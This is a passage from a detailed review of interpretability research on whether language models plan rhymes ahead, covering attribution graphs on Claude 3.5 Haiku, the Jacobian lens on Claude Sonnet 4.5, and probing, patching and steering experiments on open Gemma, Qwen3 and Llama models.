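A probe that predicts a rhyme from the line break may only be detecting the sound of the first line. Lindsey and colleagues instead started from the word "rabbit", which Claude 3.5 Haiku had already written, and traced which parts of the model's computation had led to it. Then they changed those parts to see whether the line changed too.

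### Tracing a word back to its causes

Single neurons are hard to interpret, so the researchers built a partial copy of the model that replaces the neurons of the feed-forward networks with features from a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates the feed-forward network of a single layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer but can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. A single feature can then represent something that would otherwise reappear in successive layers, which makes the computation easier to follow.

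The copy's features produce a slightly different output from the real feed-forward networks, so the researchers add the difference back in as error terms, which nobody can interpret. They also run the real model on the prompt, record how much attention each position gives to each earlier one, and keep those attention weights fixed in the copy. Since the error terms and attention weights differ between prompts, each copy is valid for only one prompt.

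Fixing the attention weights makes the tracing much simpler. Attention then only carries information forward in set proportions, and the input to any feature *t* is a sum of contributions from earlier features:

input to *t* = *a*₁*w*₁ₜ + *a*₂*w*₂ₜ + … + (contributions from the prompt's tokens and the error terms).

Here *a*₁ is how active the first feature is, and *w*₁ₜ is the strength of its connection to *t* on this prompt. For example, a feature with an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2. An attribution graph is a diagram with features as points and these contributions as arrows between them. The researchers start from the token the model wrote, follow the arrows back towards the prompt, and discard those that matter little. They then group features with similar meanings by hand. Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to make sense of the resulting graph,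 even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

Because the graph describes the copy, it is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues change the same features in the real model. The method holds the altered activity fixed up to a chosen layer. Direct effects on other features up to that layer have to agree with the graph, so they can't confirm it. The researchers therefore put the most weight on changes in what the model writes. They also chose the features' labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust these to suit the results.

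### The route from "grab it" to "rabbit"

If the model improvised, the graph for "rabbit" should show two sets of features meeting at the end of the line. One set would favour words that rhyme with "grab it", the other would favour words that make sense there, and "rabbit" would win because both supported it. The researchers expected to find this. Instead, important parts of the graph sat at the line break, before the second line had begun. In simplified form, the route has three steps:

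1. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et".
2. The rhyme features activate features for particular words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". These word features are active at the line break.
3. The word features at the line break activate "say rabbit" features at the last position before the rhyme, and these raise the probability that the next token is "rabbit".

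The features in the last two steps have different effects. A "say rabbit" feature pushes the model to write "rabbit" immediately. The "rabbit" feature at the line break evidently does not, since the second line starts with "His", so the model can represent the word at the line break without writing it there.

The full graph also contains features for sounds earlier in the word, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab". In a late layer, the researchers found a feature that lowers the probability of "rabbit" just before the model writes it, while raising the probability of the fragments "ra" and "bit". They suspect that features like this regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure. The model used several routes in parallel on nearly every prompt they studied, so the route through the line break may not be the only one, and planning and improvisation could both contribute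 to the same rhyme.

The model stores the rhyme on a line break, and models seem to store other information on punctuation too. In the same study, features for a harmful request were often active on the line breaks after a user's message. Lindsey and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models relied on commas for information about sentiment and on full stops for information about dates. Features often stay active over many neighbouring tokens, but the "rabbit" and "habit" features were, unusually, active only at the line break.

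### Changing the word at the line break

The researchers tested the route by suppressing and injecting features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected "green" instead, the model wrote a line that ended in "green" and made sense but no longer rhymed. They also suppressed the features for the rhyme sound and injected features for other sounds, which they report strongly affected the probabilities of the last word.

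The switch to "habit" is particularly good evidence because the graph already showed "habit" as the other candidate. If suppression had merely disrupted the model, the line would have been unlikely to end with that word. However, suppressing a feature in this study generally means pushing it to a negative multiple of its usual value, not just switching it off. This is a stronger change than removing the word from the hidden state, so the usual caution about strong steering applies.

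Lindsey and colleagues then repeated the intervention at one token after another, each time suppressing "rabbit" and "habit", injecting "green", and measuring how the probability of the last word changed. Only the intervention at the line break had an effect. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were inactive at the other tokens, so suppressing them there couldn't have done much, and the injection of "green" is the more informative part of the test. If the "green" feature simply made the model more likely to write "green" soon afterwards, injecting it just before the end of the line should have worked at least as well. It had no effect there, which suggests that the model retrieves the planned word specifically from the line break.

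The "green" feature, which the researchers found in another poem, played the same part there as "rabbit" does here. But it is also active on the word "green" in all sorts of text, even when the word is misspelled. It is part of a plan only because of where it is active and how later positions use it, so its label alone doesn't show whether the model was planning to write "green" or had just read it.

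These interventions concern a single couplet, and the sweep leaves the mechanism partly unexplained. The last position must get the word from the line break, presumably through attention, but the graph takes the attention weights as given, so it can't show why the last position reads from there. When the researchers traced how the model finds the opposite of "small" in French, one crucial step seemed to work by changing where the model attended, and that step didn't appear in the graph. If the planned word also directs attention in the poem, the graph wouldn't show that either.

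### The words before the rhyme

The experiments so far show forward planning. To test whether the planned word also affects the words leading up to it, Lindsey and colleagues made a second attribution graph, for "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In this graph, the same "rabbit" features at the line break activated a group of features for comparisons, which tend to be active before phrases such as "like a". These features then helped to produce "like".

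The researchers tested this by suppressing "rabbit" again and looking at the middle of the line. The model wrote a different transition, one that suited "habit". An improvising model could also produce "habit" after losing "rabbit", by attending back to "grab it" when it reached the end of the line, but its wording several tokens before the rhyme should not change. In Hanna and Ameisen's terms, adjusting earlier words to suit a planned one is backward planning.

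Lindsey and colleagues repeated their interventions at the line break and had the model write the whole second line again, taking 500 samples for each intervention. The model often restructured the line so that it could end in the new word, rather than writing the old line and replacing "rabbit" at the end. The researchers estimated the probability of each last word by counting how often it appeared. With 500 samples, chance typically shifts such an estimate by about two percentage points or less, so the estimates are fairly precise for this one poem.

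"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" treats these results as evidence that the model does more than predict its own text. According to the paper, the model considers several possible endings, and nudging it towards one changes what it writes. The paper describes these endings as goals that the model uses to choose its words, and makes a similar claim about a case in which the model works backwards from a hinted answer to a sum.

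The experiments support part of this, since the "rabbit" features do affect the line. But the presence of both "rabbit" and "habit" doesn't show that the model compares them. A forecast can also be spread over several words, as the probabilities for the next token usually are, and suppressing the most likely word would then leave the second most likely in front. Showing a comparison would require finding a step in which the model scores the two words against each other, and the published route doesn't include one.

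### New endings for 25 poems

To test whether the effect extended beyond the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 isn't a whole number, they probably tried both words in each poem, which would make it 35 lines out of 50. With only 50 lines, the 95% interval would still be wide, at roughly 56% to 81%.

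Three of the poems they show give a sense of the results.

| First line | Second line without injection | With "rabbit" | With "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| About moonlight, ending in "light" | "Illuminating the peaceful night" | "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." | "Upon the meadow's verdant green." |
| About rain, ending in "fall" | "Nature's symphony, enchanting us all" | "Soft and slow like a timid hare." | "And all the world is wet and green." |
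| About a bot, ending in its name, "Claude" | "Whose responses were never flawed" | "Who loved to chat like a rabbit." | "who tried to be helpful and green." |

Injecting a word clearly works in the moonlight poem. The model keeps "Illuminating" but now describes a lit path with a rabbit on it, so the sentence leads naturally to its new ending. When the injected word is "green", the model changes the whole scene to a meadow. The two lines about a bot named Claude make less sense, but both are grammatical.

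The rain poem with "rabbit" ends in "hare", so it fails by the stated measure, though Lindsey and colleagues list it among their successes. A feature that only raised the probability of the token "rabbit" wouldn't lead to a different word for a similar animal. The injection seems to have carried some of the word's meaning, so that "rabbit" worked more as a topic, a small, timid creature, than as the word the line had to end on.

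None of the six altered lines rhymes with its first line. The model still had access to the first line's sound, and had rhymed with it when left alone, but the injected word overrode it. Either the later positions use whatever word is stored at the line break without checking it against the rhyme, or the injection was strong enough to outweigh such a check. An experiment at a single injection strength can't distinguish these explanations, but weaker injections might, if the model used an injected word more readily when it rhymed.

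Injecting a word also provides narrower evidence than suppressing one. It shows that the model will use a word that researchers put at the line break, but not how often the model puts one there itself. A model that usually improvised could still respond to an injection.

### How often does the model plan?

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that in the other poems, the transcoder may have no feature for the planned word, or the model may not have planned. In the first case, the model plans its rhymes more often than the researchers could detect. In the second, it plans in some poems and improvises in others.

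Activation patching could help decide between them, because it doesn't depend on the transcoder having a feature for the word. But it requires access to the model's hidden states, and Anthropic hasn't released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the same reason, outside researchers can't repeat the original interventions and have had to look for a similar planning site in open models.

The carrot couplet is also a selected example. Across all the tasks in the study, the researchers say they got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They describe their cases as existence proofs, evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts, and warn that their choice of cases is biased towards what their tools can detect. The study therefore supports the claim that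 Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme much more strongly than any claim about how often it does.

### Planned rhymes in newer Claude models

Anthropic researchers have since reported planned rhymes in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer and larger model. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), is a broader study of words that a model represents without writing them. Instead of a transcoder, they used a method they call the Jacobian lens, which turns a hidden state into a ranked list of words.

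To build the lens, they measured how a small change to a hidden state at one position and layer changes the final-layer hidden states at that position and every later one. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, position *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Multiplying a hidden state by *J*ₗ approximates the state's typical effect on the final layer, and the model's output step then converts the result into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are words that such a state tends to make the model write, now or later. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can detect a word well before it is due. The lens also needs no separately trained features, so researchers can use it to look for any word that is a single token in the model's vocabulary.

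Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the line "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." They then swapped the hidden states' components along the lens directions for "fight" and "light", leaving the rest of those states unchanged. The model now wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light".

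As in the carrot couplet, changing the planned rhyme changed a word before it. "Light" also fits the rhyme, unlike "green" in the earlier experiments, so the altered line still works as a couplet. The evidence about where the plan is stored is weaker, because Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every token position, including the one just before "coming". The model might therefore have chosen "morning" because of the altered state at that position rather than anything stored at the start of the line. This was also a single example, so it can't show how often newer models plan.

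A larger test in the same study used a set of poems to compare the Jacobian lens with two older methods, checking whether each could recover the expected rhyme from the hidden state at the end of the first line. The Jacobian lens did substantially better than the logit lens, which applies the model's output step directly to an earlier layer. The tuned lens recovered almost none of the rhymes. It learns to match the model's next-token prediction, which at the end of a line is mostly about whitespace, so a method like this can miss a rhyme that is already present. Where all three lenses fail, the test can't show whether the model had no plan or had one that the lenses missed.

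Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to write next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still classify and extract text about as well as before, but its score for writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The drop could be explained if the removed directions included those for planned rhymes. However, removing them also damaged summaries and translations, so the sonnets may have suffered because the model lost track of their subject.

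## At which token do open models hold the coming rhyme?

In open models, researchers have mostly looked for a planning site in two places, the last word of the first line and the line break after it. Changing the hidden state at the last word changes the rhyme in most open models that can rhyme, but very few respond to the same change at the line break.

### Why the line break is better evidence than the last word

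Suppose the first line ends in "fright", and researchers replace the hidden state at that word with the one from a line ending in "fear". If the second line now ends in "appear", that doesn't show whether the model planned the word in advance. A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the second line would do the same, because the replaced state would give it the sound of "fear" to match.

If the two prompts differ only in this word and researchers replace the hidden states of "fright" with those of "fear" at every layer, the swap is nearly the same as editing the prompt. Later positions get information about "fright" only from its hidden states, either directly or through the tokens in between. The rhyme will therefore change in any model that can rhyme, whether or not it plans.

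The line break has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme there must have come from earlier positions through attention. A model could improvise a rhyme without that information, because it can still attend to "fright" one or two tokens before the line break. If a swap at the line break changes the rhyme while the first line still ends in "fright", later positions must be using something the model stored there before it began the second line.

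The model might still copy only the sound "-ight" to the line break and choose the word much later. A model could also plan at the last word of the line, if its upper layers at "fright" already represent "night". Swapping the state at "fright" can't distinguish such a plan from the word's sound, so a model that shows no effect at the line break isn't necessarily improvising.

### Probes find the rhyme at the line break in larger models

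Ma and Rui tested both places in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They distinguish two kinds of evidence. A *planning-compatible representation* is a hidden state from which a probe can predict the rhyme word much better than from other positions. A *causally active planning site* is a position where swapping in the hidden state from a run with a different rhyme makes the model use that rhyme.

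The rhyme word in the couplets came on average eight tokens after the line break. Probes at the line break predicted it far better than they did tokens at that distance in ordinary text, where they were no better than guessing from token frequencies.

Ma and Rui then compared the line break with the first token of the second line. The probes were more accurate at the line break, even though the next token is one step closer to the rhyme. A general forecast of the text should be at least as accurate at that later token. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8B, but clear in the largest model of each family. Ma and Rui used the layer with the largest gap, which probably inflates these figures a little, but hardly enough to explain 38 points.

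Larger models seem to gather information about the rhyme specifically at the line break, but the probes can't show whether the models use it.

### Only Gemma-3-27B uses what is stored there

For the patching experiments, Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of first lines. The lines in each pair end in words with similar meanings but different sounds: "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", "grief" and "pain", "fright" and "fear". This reduces the risk that a swap changes the rhyme by changing the subject. Both prompts in a pair also supply the same first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". The model completed the line 20 times for each pair, and Ma and Rui counted how often the completion rhymed with the word swapped in. In one successful swap, from "fright" to "fear", a model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

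In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, swapping the state at the last word worked well for changing the rhyme in the early layers, but the effect fell sharply around layer 30. At the same point, swapping the state at the line break began to work, and at layer 33 it produced the other rhyme in 63% of completions. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. Before layer 30, the rhyme information hasn't yet moved to the line break, so a change at the last word still reaches it. After that, later positions get the rhyme from the line break, so changing the last word has little effect.

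Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B showed no handoff. Swaps at the last word remained effective across the layers, while swaps at the line break had almost no effect at any layer. Ma and Rui also replaced the states at all layers together, with these results for some of the larger models:

| Model | Other rhyme after a swap at the last word | Other rhyme after a swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
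| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

An all-layer swap at the last word is nearly the same as editing the prompt, so the last-word column probably measures how well each model rhymes. Qwen3-0.6B, for instance, scored only 1%. The line-break column is more informative. Only Gemma-3-27B, of the 14 models, scored above 7% there, and the few successes in other models may be accidental rhymes.

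Probes detected extra rhyme information at the line break in every Gemma-3 model, but swapping the state there in Gemma-3-12B never produced the other rhyme. The probes alone therefore weren't enough to show that a model uses this information to choose its rhyme.

The experiment used only five pairs of lines. At layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B, the success rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, and the 95% interval for the average is 48% to 78%. This is enough to distinguish the model from those near zero, but not to estimate the effect precisely. As a check, Ma and Rui steered the three largest models using average differences between ten rhyme sounds. For each sound, they used 100 prompts to compute the directions and 20 to test them. Steering Gemma-3-27B at the line break, at layers between 30 and 40, produced the intended rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines. Steering there still had no clear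 effect in the other two models.

Maar and colleagues had already found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. Ma and Rui found a planning site at the line break only in Gemma3 27B, but they didn't test Gemma2, so Gemma3 27B may not be the only open model that has one.

### Five attention heads move the rhyme

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head has its own queries and keys, so different heads can collect different information from the same text. Ma and Rui looked for the heads in Gemma-3-27B that move information about the rhyme to the line break.

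They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by their attention weight from the line break to the last word. In three heads, this weight was at least 95%. Swapping the output of any single head had no measurable effect, and swapping the top three together had almost none. Swapping the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of completions. The transfer therefore seems to depend on several heads together.

These swaps don't prove that the information came from the last word, because a head can also collect information from other positions. To isolate that route, Ma and Rui used path patching, which takes two runs:

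1. They run the model on the "fright" line but replace the last word's hidden state with the one from the "fear" line. They record what the five heads now add at the line break.
2. They run the model on the original "fright" line and substitute only those recorded outputs.

In the second run, the last word is still "fright", so if the model now rhymes with "fear", the change must have travelled from the last word, through those heads, to the line break. The model rhymed with "fear" in 57% of completions. Replacing the whole state at the best single layer gave 63%, so the five heads account for about 90% of that effect. With only five pairs, the interval for this share is wide and extends above 100%.

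The result was specific to those heads. Random sets of heads never produced the other rhyme, and neither did heads chosen for attending to the comma. Adding heads beyond the top five didn't help, and with 15 heads the rate fell to 32%.

Swapping the outputs of the feed-forward networks at the line break also had no effect. In the Haiku couplet, where features stood in for the feed-forward networks, features for a rhyme sound activated features for particular words at the line break. If Gemma-3-27B turned "-ear" into "appear" in the same way and relied on the result, one might expect the swap to change the rhyme at least occasionally. The model may therefore store mostly a sound at the line break and choose the word later. This interpretation is tentative because the original sound was still present in the rest of the hidden state and could have outweighed the swap.

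They also warn that the state at the line break may influence the rhyme only when researchers replace it with a different one. But replacing the state at the last word loses its effect after layer 30, which is some evidence against this. If later positions normally took the rhyme from the last word in the upper layers, replacing that word's state in those layers should still have affected the rhyme.

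The line break is part of how Gemma3 27B normally produces a rhyme, but the model can use the last word instead. Maar and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the last word, to the line break, or to both, and it rhymed poorly only when they blocked both. With one of them available, it still rhymed and planned well, although the words before the rhyme led up to it best when it could use both.

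In Gemma2 9B, the same researchers found a feature that is active on words rhyming with "night" and on the line break after a first line ending in such a word. It isn't active on the line break after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active on the line break at all, which fits the finding that steering at the line break failed in that model.

### A test of the Haiku result on very small models

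In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat the original position sweep with open models and open cross-layer transcoders. He tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. The four models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two Qwen3 models, and they ranged from 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters.

He split the Haiku result into three claims: steering works at only one position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. An improvising model could satisfy the first claim if the position came immediately before the rhyme, so the other two claims are what make the result evidence of planning.

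Jacopin's main prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final word. In one, the third line is "She wandered in the dark about," and the fourth begins "And found a hidden passage". He suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. In all seven combinations, the intervention worked at only one position, which was the final token of the prompt in six and the token before it in the other. In a larger set of 444 pairings of prompts and injected features, 247 had a detectable effect, always strongest at the final token. Intervening at a line break never had a detectable effect on the rhyme.

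These results support the claim about a single position, but they provide little evidence about planning. The final token feeds directly into the prediction of the next word, so almost any intervention should be strongest there. Random features also worked best at that position, though far more weakly. Only two of the seven combinations gave the injected word a substantial probability (48% in Gemma 2 2B and 85% in Llama 3.2 1B), and the other five gave it less than 1%.

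A prompt that stops just before the rhyme also leaves the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ended the poems at the line break after the third line, steered the models at that point, and had them write the whole fourth line. Over 8,640 lines, including those without steering, he found no reliable change in the rhyme. The injected word tended to appear at the start of the line instead. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" came first in 703 of 720 lines. A typical line, "Around the town, she went about", still ended in the poem's own rhyme.

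The way Jacopin found his features may explain this. Lindsey and colleagues traced the written word back to its causes and found a "rabbit" feature that influenced the end of the line without making the model write "rabbit" at once. Jacopin didn't have the tools to do this with the open transcoders, so he searched for features whose output directions point towards particular words. This method favours features that make the model write a word immediately, like the "say rabbit" features in Haiku. In his main prompts, the features he suppressed were also inactive at the final token, so suppressing them there didn't remove a planned word.

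To reduce this bias, Jacopin examined every active feature at the line breaks and at other positions, and counted those that pointed to the coming rhyme. They were no more common at the line breaks than in the middle of a line. But this test also depends on the features' output directions, and he ran it on only one prompt per combination. He acknowledges that the steering and the count could both have missed a plan in a more abstract or distributed form.

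### Patching the line break without a transcoder

Activation patching avoids having to find the right feature. Jacopin used pairs of poems that were identical through the third line except for that line's last word, which set a different rhyme. He replaced the hidden state at one poem's line break with the other poem's, at every layer, and had Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line. The model used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines with patching and 4 of 1,260 without it. That difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.12), and Jacopin estimates that the test could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

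The model rhymed with the third line only about 30% of the time, with or without the patch, so even a complete transfer of the rhyme could have changed only about that share of the lines. That would still have been several hundred lines rather than 11.

The states at the two line breaks differed slightly, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925 (vectors pointing in the same direction have a similarity of 1). The line break therefore contains some information about which word ended the previous line, but the model doesn't seem to use it for the rhyme. This matches Ma and Rui's results in other small models, and Nainani and colleagues also concluded that Gemma-2-2B improvises on the carrot couplet.

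Jacopin tested patching only on Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B didn't rhyme often enough in poems of this kind. He calls his findings a boundary condition rather than a refutation, meaning that the Haiku result may hold only in larger models. His data are consistent with that explanation but aren't enough to test it. He also considers improvisation the simplest explanation for the behavior of the models he studied, but he doesn't present it as a finding, because he infers it only from failing to find a plan.

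### What could explain the difference from Haiku?

A model may need a minimum size to hold the coming rhyme at the line break, but size clearly isn't sufficient. Jacopin estimates that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than his models, and in Ma and Rui's sample, the effect appeared only at 27B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice that size, shows almost no effect at the line break. Steering works there on Gemma2 9B, but patching doesn't redirect the larger Gemma-3-12B. Any minimum size probably differs between families.

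The model family seems to matter too, since both open models with a clear effect are from Google's Gemma series. Tokenization alone doesn't explain the effect. Gemma treats a comma and the line break after it as two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine them into one, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also keep them separate and don't use the line break. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma-3-27B differs because of its architecture or its training.

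Feature discovery can explain much of Jacopin's failure to steer the rhyme, but not the patching results, because neither he nor Ma and Rui needed features for patching. The steering results are also uncertain because of the strength of the intervention. Lindsey and colleagues published no numerical value, and Jacopin found that the best strength varied from 1 to 25 between his combinations.

The prompts explain some of the difference between Haiku and Jacopin's models. His main prompts left no room for planning, and he needed the longer poems because his small models, which had no chat training, never rhymed on bare prompts. But Ma and Rui used couplets much like the one in the Haiku study and still found no use of the line break in Qwen3 or Llama-3. Chat training is unlikely to be essential, since Maar and colleagues could steer the line break in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B with or without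 chat training.

Like Gemma3 27B, Haiku may draw on both the last word of the first line and the line break, although the original result suggests that it relies on the line break. Maar and colleagues point out that the original study didn't analyse the hidden states at the last word. Its position sweep also tested features for whole words, so it couldn't show whether changing the rhyme sound at the last word would work as well. Only Anthropic can test whether Haiku uses both positions.

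The Qwen3 results fit Hanna and Ameisen's finding that these models often identify a rhyme ahead of time but seldom plan far ahead. A model could show this pattern by reading the sound from the first line's last word and then finding a rhyme partway through the second line.

Jacopin's next question is how small a model can be and still reproduce the whole Haiku result, including the word features at the line break. Gemma2 9B would be a good place to start, since steering works on it and a rhyme feature is active at the right position. Researchers would still need to find a feature for a particular word, such as "night", and show that suppressing it at the line break changes how the model ends the line.

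## Is the line written to fit the planned rhyme?

A model can settle on a rhyme early and still write most of the line without regard to it. Maar and colleagues gave Gemma2 9B the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". One of its second lines was "And stood for many years, a steadfast trick". This rhymes, but "trick" doesn't follow from the rest of the line and looks as if the model forced it in at the end. Another attempt, "And stood for years, enduring every trick", is a little better because a house can endure things.

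Backward planning would mean that the model chose "enduring every" because a word like "trick" was coming. Evidence that it had stored "-ick" before it began the second line wouldn't show this. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words before it, but that result comes from a single couplet.

Two groups have since tested open models on around a thousand first lines each, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present in models with one billion parameters or more, while Hanna and Ameisen report that even large models "seldom plan far ahead" when they complete couplets.

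### Cutting off the last word

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 1,050 first lines, 105 for each of ten rhyme families. A rhyme family is a set of words that rhyme, such as "king" and "ring". They used 85 lines from each family to compute steering vectors and kept the other 20 for testing.

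They added a steering vector, the scaled difference between two rhyme families' average hidden states, at either the last word of the first line or the line break. For each model and pair of rhymes, they used the layer and position with the largest effect. The model then wrote 50 second lines for each of the 20 test lines, or 1,000 couplets per pair. With steering, most models ended their lines in the new rhyme about as often as they had used the original rhyme without steering. The exceptions were the weakest rhymers, the versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B without chat training.

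That result concerns only the last word. To find out whether the words before it lead up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues use what they call regeneration:

1. The model completes the couplet, for example with "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
2. The researchers delete the first line, so that nothing tells the model to rhyme with "brick".
3. They delete the last word as well, which leaves "And stood for years, enduring every".
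4. The model supplies a new last word, and they check whether it rhymes with "brick".

If the model had written the middle of the line without regard to the rhyme, the new word would rhyme with "brick" only by chance. The baseline for chance is the average rate at which the new words fall into the other rhyme families. All 23 models beat this baseline.

They then repeated the test on lines the models had written under steering. Deleting the first line also deletes the token that carried the steering vector, so only the words of the second line can indicate the new rhyme. The models restored the new rhyme about as often as they had restored the original one in unsteered lines. In Gemma3 27B, the two rates were also close within individual rhyme families. Steering had evidently changed the middle of the line to suit the new ending.

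The test has a weakness, though, because the second line still reflects the first line's subject after the first line is deleted. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". "Sing" is a natural end to a line about a bird, whether or not the model was planning to rhyme with "wing". Many words that rhyme with "night" also have related meanings, such as "light" and "bright". The steered lines are better evidence, since the first line keeps its subject while the rhyme changes. But the steering vector is an average over 85 lines, and if the "-ight" lines are mostly about light and darkness, it will represent some of that subject as well as the sound. An experiment could check this by having the models write unrhymed second lines to the same first lines. If regeneration still produced the first line's rhyme as often, the subject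 would explain the result.

Regeneration also tests only the last word, so a model could beat chance even if it ignored the rhyme until it chose the second-to-last word. For instance, "golden" makes "light" fairly likely whatever the rest of the line contains.

### How early the words change

Maar and colleagues also measured where in the line steering starts to matter. They took second lines that a model had written without steering, ran it over each line again with and without the steering vector, and compared its predictions at every token. One measure is whether the most probable next token changes. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

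*D* = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is a token's probability without steering, *q* is its probability with steering, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. *D* is zero when the predictions are identical, and the researchers counted a token as strongly affected when *D* was above 1.

In one line by Gemma3 27B, steering from "-ee" to "-ight" changed the most probable next word after the first word, "Now", from "it" to "all". The predictions were still similar overall, and *D* rose above 1 only at a later comma.

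Larger models and chat-trained models generally had more affected tokens. The position of the first effect varied much less with model size. Among models that rhymed reliably, an earlier effect was not associated with better rhymes, and sometimes a model wrote a suitable rhyming word before the line had reached a natural end. These measures show that information about the rhyme influences the middle of the line, but a changed word doesn't necessarily prepare for the new rhyme.

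### Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B

Most of these results come from steering at the last word of the first line, typically in the lower layers. Steering there may only change the sound the model later matches. Steering at the line break also has a strong effect in only two of the models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In both, it is slightly less effective than steering at the last word but gives similar regeneration scores, so the effect on the middle of the line doesn't depend on changing the last word's hidden state in these models.

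The steered lines vary in how well they lead up to the rhyme word. In one test on Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues steered at the line break along the difference between a feature for words that rhyme with "night" and a feature for words that rhyme with "deep". After a first line ending in "weep", the model ended 832 of 1,000 second lines with an "-ight" rhyme. "For dreams that vanished in the lonely, darkest night" leads up to its last word well. In another line, a will that holds back tears is "strong and bright", but "strong and deep" would have fit just as well.

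To find how information about the planned rhyme reaches the middle of the line, the researchers steered the chat-trained Gemma2 9B at the line break and looked for places where its predictions changed sharply. Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, mattered most. The researchers tested them by running the model without steering and replacing only these heads' outputs at the current token with their outputs from the steered run.

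They scored the result with *d*, the logarithm of the odds of the steered continuation's first token against the unsteered one's. The share of the steering effect that the two heads recover is

(*d* with the heads replaced − *d* without steering) / (*d* with steering − *d* without steering).

For the house of brick, *d* was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with the two heads replaced, so the share is 7.21/8.08, or 89%. The model gave "every" about 13 times the probability of "sun" without steering, but with the heads replaced it gave "sun" about 100 times the probability of "every".

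| Second line so far | Without steering | With steering | Share recovered by the two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And stood for years, enduring" | "every trick" | "sun and rain" | 89% |
| "Now he's laid upon the floor," | "in vain" | "quite sick" | 59% |
| "Soaring above" | "where true joy will sing" | "bathed in golden light" | 93% |
| "Echoing whispers of legends, though the" | "day and the night" | "ages they sing" | 66% |

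In the last couplet, replacing the heads moved the odds most of the way but left the model still favouring "day".

Throughout the second line, both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break. But the information they gather contributes much to the next token only at certain points, usually towards the end of the line. The feed-forward networks in layers 30 to 39 then turn that information into particular words, and replacing these networks' outputs recovers almost the whole effect.

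This is probably the best evidence of backward planning for a rhyme in an open model. A house can endure sun and rain, so "sun" makes "rain" a natural ending in a way that "every" doesn't. The planning is short-range, though, since the first changed word in the four steered lines comes one to three words before the rhyme. The researchers also chose these points because the predictions changed a lot there, so the examples can't show how often Gemma2 9B plans this way.

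### How Qwen3 models find their rhymes

Hanna and Ameisen traced rhymes that models had already written. They had Qwen3-32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics. Smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then completed the couplets, always choosing the most probable token. According to a pronouncing dictionary, about 60% of Qwen3-14B's couplets rhymed exactly, and about 80% rhymed if only the vowel had to match. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root," Qwen3-14B wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit". The 8B model wrote "A love that time cannot undo", which shares only the vowel with "root".

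For each model, they built attribution graphs for up to 100 couplets that did rhyme, starting from the rhyme word and working back. In the larger models, the graphs had a common pattern. One of Qwen3-14B's couplets shows how it works:

> Fury burns where calm once stayed,
> Hope flickers where the shadows laid,

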